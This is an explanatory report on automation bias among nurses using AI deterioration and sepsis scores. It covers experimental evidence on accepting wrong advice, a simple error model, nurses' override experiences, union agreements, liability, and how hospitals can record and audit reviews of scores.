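Experienced doctors do better when given wrong advice partly because they know more to begin with. On the three eardrum photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience and from 35% to 17% among medical students, so both groups lost about the same number of percentage points. The comparison is rough because there were only 34 doctors in the experienced group.

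Specific skill may matter more than years of work. In the 2024 wound study, staff with certified wound care training agreed with 29% of the wrong advice, while staff without it agreed with 46%. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was still about 12 percentage points. Staff who had judged more wounds correctly without help also accepted wrong advice less often, and those who saw more benefit in the system accepted it more often.

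Radiography students said they had changed their minds after 33% of the AI's diagnoses, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, likewise describes non-specialists and resident doctors as likely to benefit from AI help but also more prone to accept it uncritically. The hospital staff who need a score most may therefore be least able to tell when it is wrong.

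Teaching people about AI doesn't solve this by itself. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. A nurse may know that scores can be wrong and still not recognize that a particular score is wrong. To recognize it, she needs to know what a deteriorating patient looks like.

### How a good nurse and a good score can do worse together

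A formula helps to show when following a score does harm. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, uses this one in a simulation:

error = R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p)

R is how often the nurse follows the score, A is how often the score is right, and p is how often her own judgement is right. The first part is the mistakes she makes by following a wrong score, and the second is the mistakes she makes when she relies on her own judgement.

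As an invented example, suppose the score is right 80% of the time, the nurse is right 85% of the time, and she follows the score in 70% of cases.

error = 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.185

The nurse is wrong 18.5% of the time with the score, compared with 15% without it. Her error rate with the score is a weighted average of the score's error rate and her error rate without it, so it can't be lower than the lower of the two. If she is as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice, a score that is less accurate than she is can only make her less accurate.

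The result changes if she is better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose she follows 95% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, and otherwise uses her own judgement. The table shows both cases for 1,000 decisions.

| | Follows 70% of all advice | Follows 95% of right advice, 30% of wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score right (800 decisions), nurse overrides it and is wrong | 36 | 6 |
| Score wrong (200 decisions), nurse follows it | 140 | 60 |
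| Score wrong, nurse uses her own judgement and is also wrong | 9 | 21 |
| **Total mistakes** | **185 (18.5%)** | **87 (8.7%)** |
| Times she followed the score | 700 | 820 |

Her error rate falls to 8.7%, well below the rate for either her or the score alone. She also follows the score more often, 820 times instead of 700. A nurse's override rate, whether low or high, therefore doesn't prove how carefully she reviews scores.

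If the nurse follows 95% of right advice, she does better with the score than without it as long as she follows less than about two-thirds of wrong advice. The assumption that she follows 30% of wrong advice is also plausible. In the wound studies, nurses agreed with 39% of wrong advice, but about 21% of answers given without advice were also wrong. If the photographs were equally difficult, the nurses followed roughly a quarter of the wrong advice.

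All of this assumes that the nurse is right 85% of the time whether or not the score is wrong. Often she will be less accurate when the score is wrong. A patient's unusual symptoms may lead both to the wrong answer, and a chart entry that makes the score wrong will also mislead a nurse who reads only the chart. Suppose she is right about only 60% of the patients the score gets wrong and 91% of the others, which still averages 85%. Her error rate with the better pattern of following then rises from 8.7% to about 12%.

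In the experiments, the cases the AI got wrong were sometimes harder for people and sometimes easier. Doctors judging photographs of eardrums without help were right on 67% of those where the AI would later give correct advice, but 41% of those where its advice would be wrong. The researchers chose which photographs the AI would get wrong, so real software might behave differently. Unaided radiographers were right on 62% of the X-rays the AI got wrong and 49% of those it got right. The nursing experiment also included patients who were easy for people and hard for the algorithm.

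A bedside review is most useful when the nurse has information that the software lacks. Mrs Abbott's nurse could see that she was pale and knew her usual blood pressure, so the nurse's judgement didn't depend on the readings that produced the score of 0. A nurse who looked only at those readings would probably have been reassured.

Tajima's simulation takes its estimate of how often people follow advice from three experiments, not from measurements of how nurses use scores. The 3,502 participants, recruited online, used a computer's help to guess whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. In one experiment, participants hardly adjusted to the computer's accuracy. They agreed with it 64% of the time when it was right about half the time, and 66% of the time when it was right 80% of the time. Nurses caring for patients might adjust more, but nobody has collected the data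 to show it.

Tajima assumed, rather than measured, how experience and difficult tasks change reliance. Tajima based the assumption about experience partly on the odds ratio of 1.89 from the wound study, treating it as evidence that longer experience protects against wrong advice. In their abstract, however, Kücking and colleagues link experience only to better overall accuracy.

The simulation's main result should therefore not become a purchasing standard. The simulation estimates that a tool must be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10% when inexperienced nurses use it for complex decisions, but Tajima calls such figures illustrative. The 89% threshold also has the same flaw as vendors' overall "accuracy" figures, since a deterioration score that never flagged anyone could meet it if few patients deteriorated. The formula treats every mistake as equally bad, but a missed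 deterioration usually matters far more than an unnecessary visit.

### From the laboratory to the ward

Laboratory tasks are good for showing that wrong advice causes mistakes, because researchers know the right answer and can compare judgements of similar cases with and without the advice. On a ward, staff may not learn for hours whether a score was wrong, and even then they can't know what the nurse would have done without it.

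The experiments can't show how often nurses on a ward follow wrong scores, partly because the proportion of wrong advice on a ward is so different. In the 2024 wound study, half the advice was wrong, and in the eardrum study, the advice was wrong for one photograph in seven. With the deterioration score in the earlier example, four out of five alerts are false, but only about 1 in 55 low scores is wrong. Nurses on that ward would get plenty of practice at doubting alerts but almost none at doubting low scores. An exercise with ten patients can't reproduce the effect of seeing low scores turn out to be right for months.

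This difference probably makes omission errors more dangerous on wards than the experiments suggest. Kücking and colleagues cite research from outside health care in which people trusted a system more, and performed worse, when it was highly reliable and they had used it for a long time. Nurses might therefore be less prepared for errors in a more accurate score, even though there would be fewer of them.

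Ward conditions could also make automation bias worse. The 2024 wound study excluded time pressure and heavy workload by design, but both are normal on a night shift. *MDEF-AI* describes automation bias as strongest under time pressure. A score is also harder to check than a photograph, and people defer to software more when its output is hard to verify.

Nurses on a ward, unlike participants in these experiments, can touch the patient's hand, repeat a reading, ask a relative what has changed, or wait half an hour and look again. They are also accountable for what happens to the patient, which may make them more careful than someone completing an online exercise.

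The little evidence from real care suggests that clinicians catch many errors but far from all. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the patient got unnecessary drugs to treat the rhythm or prevent clots. These clinicians could check the label against the tracing, but a nurse reviewing a learned score has nothing equivalent that would settle whether the score is right.

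Records of nurses' reviews can't show by themselves whether nurses would catch a wrong score. In *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026) audited 87 nurses who used a live deterioration score at a Romanian hospital. They checked whether the nurses had documented a verification, but did not test whether the nurses would have noticed an error.

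## Organising, recording and auditing the review

Records of reviews don't reliably show how carefully nurses check scores, because a nurse can document a check she barely made and may not record a careful one. To find out whether reviews catch wrong scores, a hospital must first give nurses a fair chance of catching them, then compare the nurses' decisions with what happened to the patients.

### What the reviewer needs

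A reviewer needs training, time to see the patient, access to the data behind the score, authority to override it without fear of punishment, and someone to call when their judgment conflicts with the protocol.

Hospitals can easily underestimate how long it takes to review an alert. The ten minutes per alert assumed earlier covers a walk to the bed and a repeat reading or two, but no phone calls or paperwork. In *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in a nurses' union magazine, Kaiser rapid response nurse Mitchell says he could spend close to an hour following up false alerts. He has to call the attending physician, and then both of them write a report. It isn't clear whether he means one alert or several, so a hospital should time the whole task on its own wards before choosing a threshold.

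Training in the software is probably the easiest of the five to supply, but it doesn't remove concerns about overreliance. Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 210 intensive care nurses at six Egyptian hospitals, and 81% had received some training or support in using AI tools. The 14 nurses they interviewed still raised concerns about overreliance and training. The wound studies suggested that skill in the clinical task itself may protect a reviewer better than training in the software.

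Access to the data means the nurse can see each reading behind the score and when staff took it. Without these details, a nurse who doubts a score has nothing specific to check.

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a woman with failing kidneys, prevailed because a physician happened to overhear the argument. A hospital can't count on that, so it should name someone on every shift, other than the person who gave the order, who can settle such a disagreement within minutes.

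### Asking for the nurse's judgement before showing the score

A hospital can ask a nurse how worried she is before it shows her the score, or show her the score and then ask whether she agrees. If it asks first, the score can't sway her answer. An auditor can also use the record of that answer to tell whether the score changed her mind and whether she was right to change it.

The evidence for asking nurses for their own judgement before showing them the score is weaker than the argument for it. In the eardrum experiment, every participant answered unaided first, and wrong advice still changed more than half of their correct answers. Because nobody saw the advice first, the experiment can't show whether answering first helped. A nurse who has just charted "very worried" may also be harder to sway.

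There is better evidence that showing the score straight away can help patients. Staff saw CONCERN's coloured icon and received RWJBarnabas's automatic calls without first being asked for their own judgement, and both studies reported fewer deaths. Neither study compared this with asking for staff's judgement first, which might have worked as well or better.

The choice therefore depends mostly on how much harm a delay could cause. For a deterioration alert, waiting for a busy nurse to answer the question could seriously harm the patient. Hiding the number would also achieve little, since a nurse who receives the alert already knows the score is high.

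It is sensible to ask for a nurse's review before acting on a proposal to check Mrs Hall less often, because a delay does almost no harm. The same is true of most discharge planning and of deciding whom to approach about end-of-life care.

Hospitals could also routinely record how worried nurses are about each patient. If a rating takes 15 seconds, rating 300 inpatients every four hours would take 7.5 hours of nursing time a day, while rating them once per twelve-hour shift would take 2.5 hours. Once per shift is manageable, and it would produce a useful list of patients who, like Mrs Abbott, have a low score but a worried nurse.

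### What nurses report from the wards

Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who found the chest sensor's alerts vague, also told The Wall Street Journal about an alert she felt unable to override, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. The software flagged a leukaemia patient for sepsis. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and had not accounted for the leukaemia, but she understood the rules to require a blood test unless a physician approved an override. She said she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test was negative.

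UC Davis replied that its protocols recommend such tests but don't require them. It said nurses don't face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless the decision is "blatantly against standards of care", and that a nurse with strong doubts should use her judgement and contact the physician.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a policy can allow something that staff believe it forbids. The alert may have been reasonable despite the negative test, since most sepsis alerts are false but a few are very valuable. It is more troubling that an experienced nurse thought she had no choice.

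Hart's hospital declined to discuss his case. A spokesperson told Scientific American that AI supports the judgement of its care teams and does not supersede it. Neither his story nor Beebe's includes a punishment, but a nurse who fears one may comply with an alert. A hospital can test its own policy by asking a few night nurses what would happen if they overrode an alert and were wrong.

Other nurses seem to defer to the algorithm without being pressured. Jeff Breslin, who has trained nurses in Michigan for years, told the Journal that newer nurses who grew up with digital technology often trust the algorithm over their own observations. This is one trainer's impression, but it fits the experiments in which less experienced staff accepted more wrong advice.

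Experienced nurses can also respond to a score without much thought. In *Automaticity and Habit in Recognition and Responses to Clinical Deterioration*, Smith, Chua and colleagues (2026) surveyed 220 nursing staff at four hospitals that use NEWS2, two in the United Kingdom and one each in Singapore and Finland. The survey listed 22 steps in spotting deterioration and calling for help. For each step they performed, staff rated statements from 1 to 5, including one about doing it "without thinking".

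The average ratings ranged from 3.5 to 4.0, which suggests that all 22 steps were partly habitual. Years in the job made no significant difference. Staff volunteered for the survey and described their own behaviour, so it can't show what they do on a busy night. It also measured habit, which isn't the same as trust in a score.

Habit often helps here, because a nurse who calls for help at a NEWS2 of 7 without deliberating loses no time, but it helps less when the score is wrong. The least habitual steps were asking relatives how the patient seemed and talking to them about the deterioration, and fewer staff did these. A daughter's remark was one of the best clues that Mrs Abbott was ill, but nothing in NEWS2 prompts a nurse to ask relatives what they have noticed.

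### The 2024 union survey

The most quoted figures on overriding come from a survey by National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, which more than 2,300 of its members answered between January and March 2024. Where employers used scores to predict outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not modify the score to reflect their judgement. Where devices used images or sound to assess things such as pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the result.

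These figures are more than two years old, and they may well overstate the problem because they describe union members who chose to respond while their union was campaigning for a pause on AI in health care. Nogueira and Gleason cite the survey in their opinion article *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise* and add that "most can't override the algorithm", which is a stronger claim than either percentage supports.

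Preventing nurses from changing a score is different from preventing them from overriding it. Nobody should be able to change Mrs Abbott's NEWS2 from 0 to 7 because she looks ill, since the total would no longer reflect her recorded observations. But her nurse needs to be able to correct wrong entries, record disagreement with the score and act on clinical judgement.

In an earlier survey, which Becker's Hospital Review also reports, the same union asked nurses more directly about overriding AI. Of 1,042 nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Within that group, 17% could override the software, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The 31% is only about 78 nurses, and the question covered staffing as well as patient care.

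Nurses' organizations don't all oppose these tools. Brad Goettl is chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, which includes the American Nurses Association. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), he warns that developers build tools without nurses' input and that these tools can add to nurses' work. But he also sees promise in sepsis warnings, giving the example of a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours, when only the last reading would set off an ordinary alarm.

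Goettl wants hospitals to involve both a nurse who specializes in information systems and one who works on the unit. The first can explain how an alert moves through the record, and the second knows what work the alert interrupts. The same two nurses would be well suited to design the review.

Developers and hospitals mostly respond to complaints by defending the tools. Epic told Scientific American that studies had found its sepsis model improved outcomes and that the second version performs better. Even if so, a more accurate model will still sometimes be wrong, and nurses will need permission to say when it is.

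### Policies and union agreements on overriding

A workable override policy can be short. Any nurse who has seen the patient may override a score if she records her reason and a time for the next check. The hospital will not discipline her merely because the score turns out to be right. It may still discipline her if she never went to the bedside or made up the findings. Where a protocol requires a call to the medical team, as NEWS2 does for a score of 5 or more, she still makes the call and gives her own view.

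Unions have begun to negotiate over AI, but the terms made public mostly concern how hospitals introduce it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* reports that contracts ratified at 17 HCA hospitals in 2024 give nurses a say in the introduction of new technology. HCA replied that it already works closely with nurses and doctors on technology. The contract that ended a strike at NewYork-Presbyterian in February 2026 includes limits on AI, according to HealthDay's *Final Group of Striking Nurses Returns to Work in New York* (2026).

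Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract in October 2026, less than a month after signalling that they were willing to strike (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) calls the contract's AI protections a first.

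The agreement closest to a right to override came from Keck Medicine of USC, a Los Angeles health system. Hwang reports that Keck planned to install software that rates how much nursing each patient needs. After the nurses prepared to picket, management issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on the hours of care. A nurse there can point to the memo when the software rates a patient's needs too low, but the memo covers only staffing, not deterioration alerts.

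Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions took a more cooperative approach in 2025, with an agreement that covers about 62,000 workers. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) examines it in detail. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes it as the first comprehensive agreement by a major American health care employer to include workers at every stage, from identifying problems to designing tools and training staff. The agreement's text, *AI and Technology* (Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, 2025), also commits both sides to telling staff promptly about technology that affects their work.

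MIT Sloan reports that frontline workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them about it. Such reassurance should help a hospital introduce a good score, but it could also make nurses slower to question a bad one. The same representatives should therefore also tell nurses how often the score is wrong.

An agreement helps only if staff can enforce it. OFNHP (2026), one of the Alliance's unions, told members that many key terms would move into its local contract, where the union can file grievances over violations. At Montefiore, another of the New York hospitals in the strike, the union and the hospital soon disagreed about what their new contract meant. Thubron, in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, reports that the union said the hospital breached the contract's AI terms by laying off 12 nurses who handled insurance reviews. The hospital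 called the union's claims inaccurate and misleading. Wording on risk scores should therefore be specific enough for a night supervisor to apply.

### Who may answer for harm

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* by Wells and Park. They write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible for errors. They cite the National Nurses United survey and the Scientific American article for this claim, so they add little independent evidence. But others share this concern. Berlin and Murphy, in *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing*, list clear accountability among the things nurses are likely to need before they use AI more widely, and the American Academy of Nursing says liability still has to be addressed.

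Until courts or legislatures say more, ordinary negligence law is the best guide. The test is whether the nurse acted as a reasonably careful nurse would have in the same position. Following a score is therefore not a complete defence, and overriding one isn't negligent in itself. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so an injured patient will often claim against the hospital, but any discipline by a licensing board applies to the nurse personally. The details vary by state and country.

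| What happened | Nurse | Hospital | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| She trusted a wrong low score and the patient got worse | May answer if she ignored signs a careful nurse would have acted on | May answer for her mistake, and for its own if it never tested the score or left her no time | May answer if a defect or a missing warning misled her |
| She overrode a correct alert | May answer if she didn't examine the patient or had no good reason | May answer for her mistake, and for its own if it flooded her with false alarms | Less likely, since the alert was right |
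| She followed a wrong alert and the treatment did harm | May answer if the danger was plain to see, as with Hart's patient | May answer for a protocol that left no room for judgement | May answer if a defect caused the alert |

A physician who ordered the treatment may also be responsible. The hospital's contract with the software company may determine whether the hospital or the company pays, so someone should read it before the hospital signs.

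These rules give a nervous nurse a reason to follow the score. She can point to the protocol if she follows a wrong alert, but if she overrides a correct one, the chart shows that she dismissed a red warning, and she may feel on her own. A hospital that wants honest reviews should state in writing that it will support a nurse who saw the patient and recorded a sensible reason.

### A record in five lines

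A good record helps the next nurse understand the decision and is the best protection for the nurse who made it. It needs only five lines. The examples use Mr Doyle, whose breathing rate somebody had mistyped, and Mrs Abbott, who was bleeding internally with a NEWS2 score of 0.

| | Mr Doyle | Mrs Abbott |
|---|---|---|
| Score and time | Learned score 68 at 2.15 pm | NEWS2 0 at 4.40 pm, learned score in lowest band |
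| Findings | Talking and eating. Breathing 14 over a full minute; chart said 41. Pulse 102. Knee pain, dressing dry | Pale, clammy, slow to answer. Blood pressure 114, usually about 155. Little urine. Daughter worried |
| Decision | Alert overridden, entry corrected, painkiller given | Surgical doctor called at 4.45 pm |
| Reason | Wrong breathing rate; missed painkiller probably explains the pulse | Worse than her readings suggest |
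| Next check | Pulse at 3.30 pm; call the physician if still above 100 | Readings every 15 minutes until the doctor comes |

Nurses should record the reason in their own words. Choosing an option such as "clinical judgement" from a menu is quicker, but the next nurse learns nothing from it. The findings should include at least one thing that wasn't in the chart before the review, because that is the simplest evidence that somebody went to see the patient.

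Software usually opens a review form only when it sends an alert. Mrs Abbott's score never triggered an alert, so her nurse needs a way to open the same form herself. Otherwise the hospital will have hundreds of records of false alarms but none of patients the score missed.

### An audit of 200 alerts

Suppose a hospital audits 200 deterioration alerts, each for a different patient. Forty of the patients deteriorated. Nurses acted on 80 alerts and overrode the other 120.

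| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total | Share who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse acted on the alert | 34 | 46 | 80 | 42.5% |
| Nurse overrode the alert | 6 | 114 | 120 | 5% |
| All alerts | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |

The software's positive predictive value was 20%. The nurses' review raised it to 42.5% among the alerts they acted on and spared the medical team 114 unnecessary calls. However, 6 patients deteriorated after a nurse had overridden a correct alert.

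The nurses did much better than chance. If they had overridden 120 alerts at random, about 24 of those patients would have deteriorated. But the hospital should also check whether a higher threshold would have worked as well. If the 80 highest scores also included 34 of the patients who deteriorated, the software could have made an equally good selection without any nursing time.

The 5% comes from only 120 overrides, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. The hospital therefore shouldn't rank wards or nurses on one month's results.

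The table also omits patients who never triggered an alert. If the score's sensitivity is 60%, about 27 more patients deteriorated without one, so alerts and review together led to action for 34 of about 67 deteriorating patients, or 51%. A report that gave only the PPV would show a large improvement but omit the fall from 60% to 51%.

Someone should read the records of all six missed patients, because very different cases can look the same in the table. One patient may have been well when the nurse saw him and had a sudden clot nine hours later, which no review could have caught. Another may have got worse within the hour and received help at the next planned check, so the override delayed her care by 40 minutes. If a third had no new readings and no next check, the nurse probably never went to see him. Of these three cases, only the last is clearly a failed review.

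Treatment can distort the other row, as it can in local validation, since some of the 46 patients who didn't deteriorate may have stayed well because a nurse acted. Auditors should also count cardiac arrests and deaths separately from rapid response calls, because the nurse may have made those calls.

### What a near-zero override rate means

On another ward, nurses override only 2% of alerts. This could mean that the score is excellent, that nurses click "accept" without reading, or that they are afraid to disagree. Smith and colleagues similarly note that following the NEWS2 protocol can come from habit, judgement or both.

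The PPV is the first thing to check. If it is 20% on this ward too, nurses overrode 4 of 200 alerts and accepted at least 156 false ones, so an accurate score can't explain the low override rate. If the PPV is 80%, nurses had few false alerts to reject. If "accept" only means that the nurse agrees to go and look, a low override rate is harmless, and the hospital should measure what the nurse does next. Three further checks show whether anyone is really reviewing the scores.

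| Check | If nurses aren't really reviewing | If nurses check and the score is good |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of accepted alerts | No visit or new reading; acceptance within seconds | New findings soon after the alert |
| Wrong scores in a simulation | Nurses accept most of them | Nurses reject most of them and still accept the right ones |
| Patients who deteriorated without an alert | Nobody called until the emergency | A nurse had often called already |

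For the first check, a second nurse might read 30 accepted alerts and 30 low scores that staff relied on. She should see only what the first nurse could have known at the time, not what happened to the patient, because a decision looks worse to someone who knows it ended badly.

The second check uses invented patients, because staff should never put false scores in a real patient's record, where a doctor might act on them. A set of 20 cases could include 10 with correct scores and 10 with errors, such as a mistyped breathing rate, oxygen that nobody charted, or a patient like Mrs Abbott whose readings all look normal. Without the correct scores, a nurse who rejected everything would get full marks. Participants should be able to repeat a reading or question an actor playing a relative, since real reviews depend on information from outside the software.

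Nurses who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so a good result is only weak reassurance, but a bad one is more informative. If 20 nurses accept 120 of the 200 wrong scores between them, the ward's reviews are unlikely to catch many errors. One nurse's results are too few to judge her by, and the hospital should use them for teaching. If she expects discipline, she will call for help in every case out of caution, and the test will not measure her judgement.

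The third check matters most for low scores, because no alert draws attention to them. Beebe told Hwang that she had sent patients to intensive care without the sepsis warning going off. Every hospital has such patients, usually few enough to review them all, and the earlier example had 16 among 1,000 patients. In each case, the auditor looks for signs that were present before the emergency, such as a relative's concern or a blood pressure well below normal for that patient, and for any call a nurse made despite the low score.

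Nurses should hear the results for their own patients. A nurse who overrides an alert has often gone home by the time anyone knows whether she was right, and she can't learn from the result unless somebody tells her.
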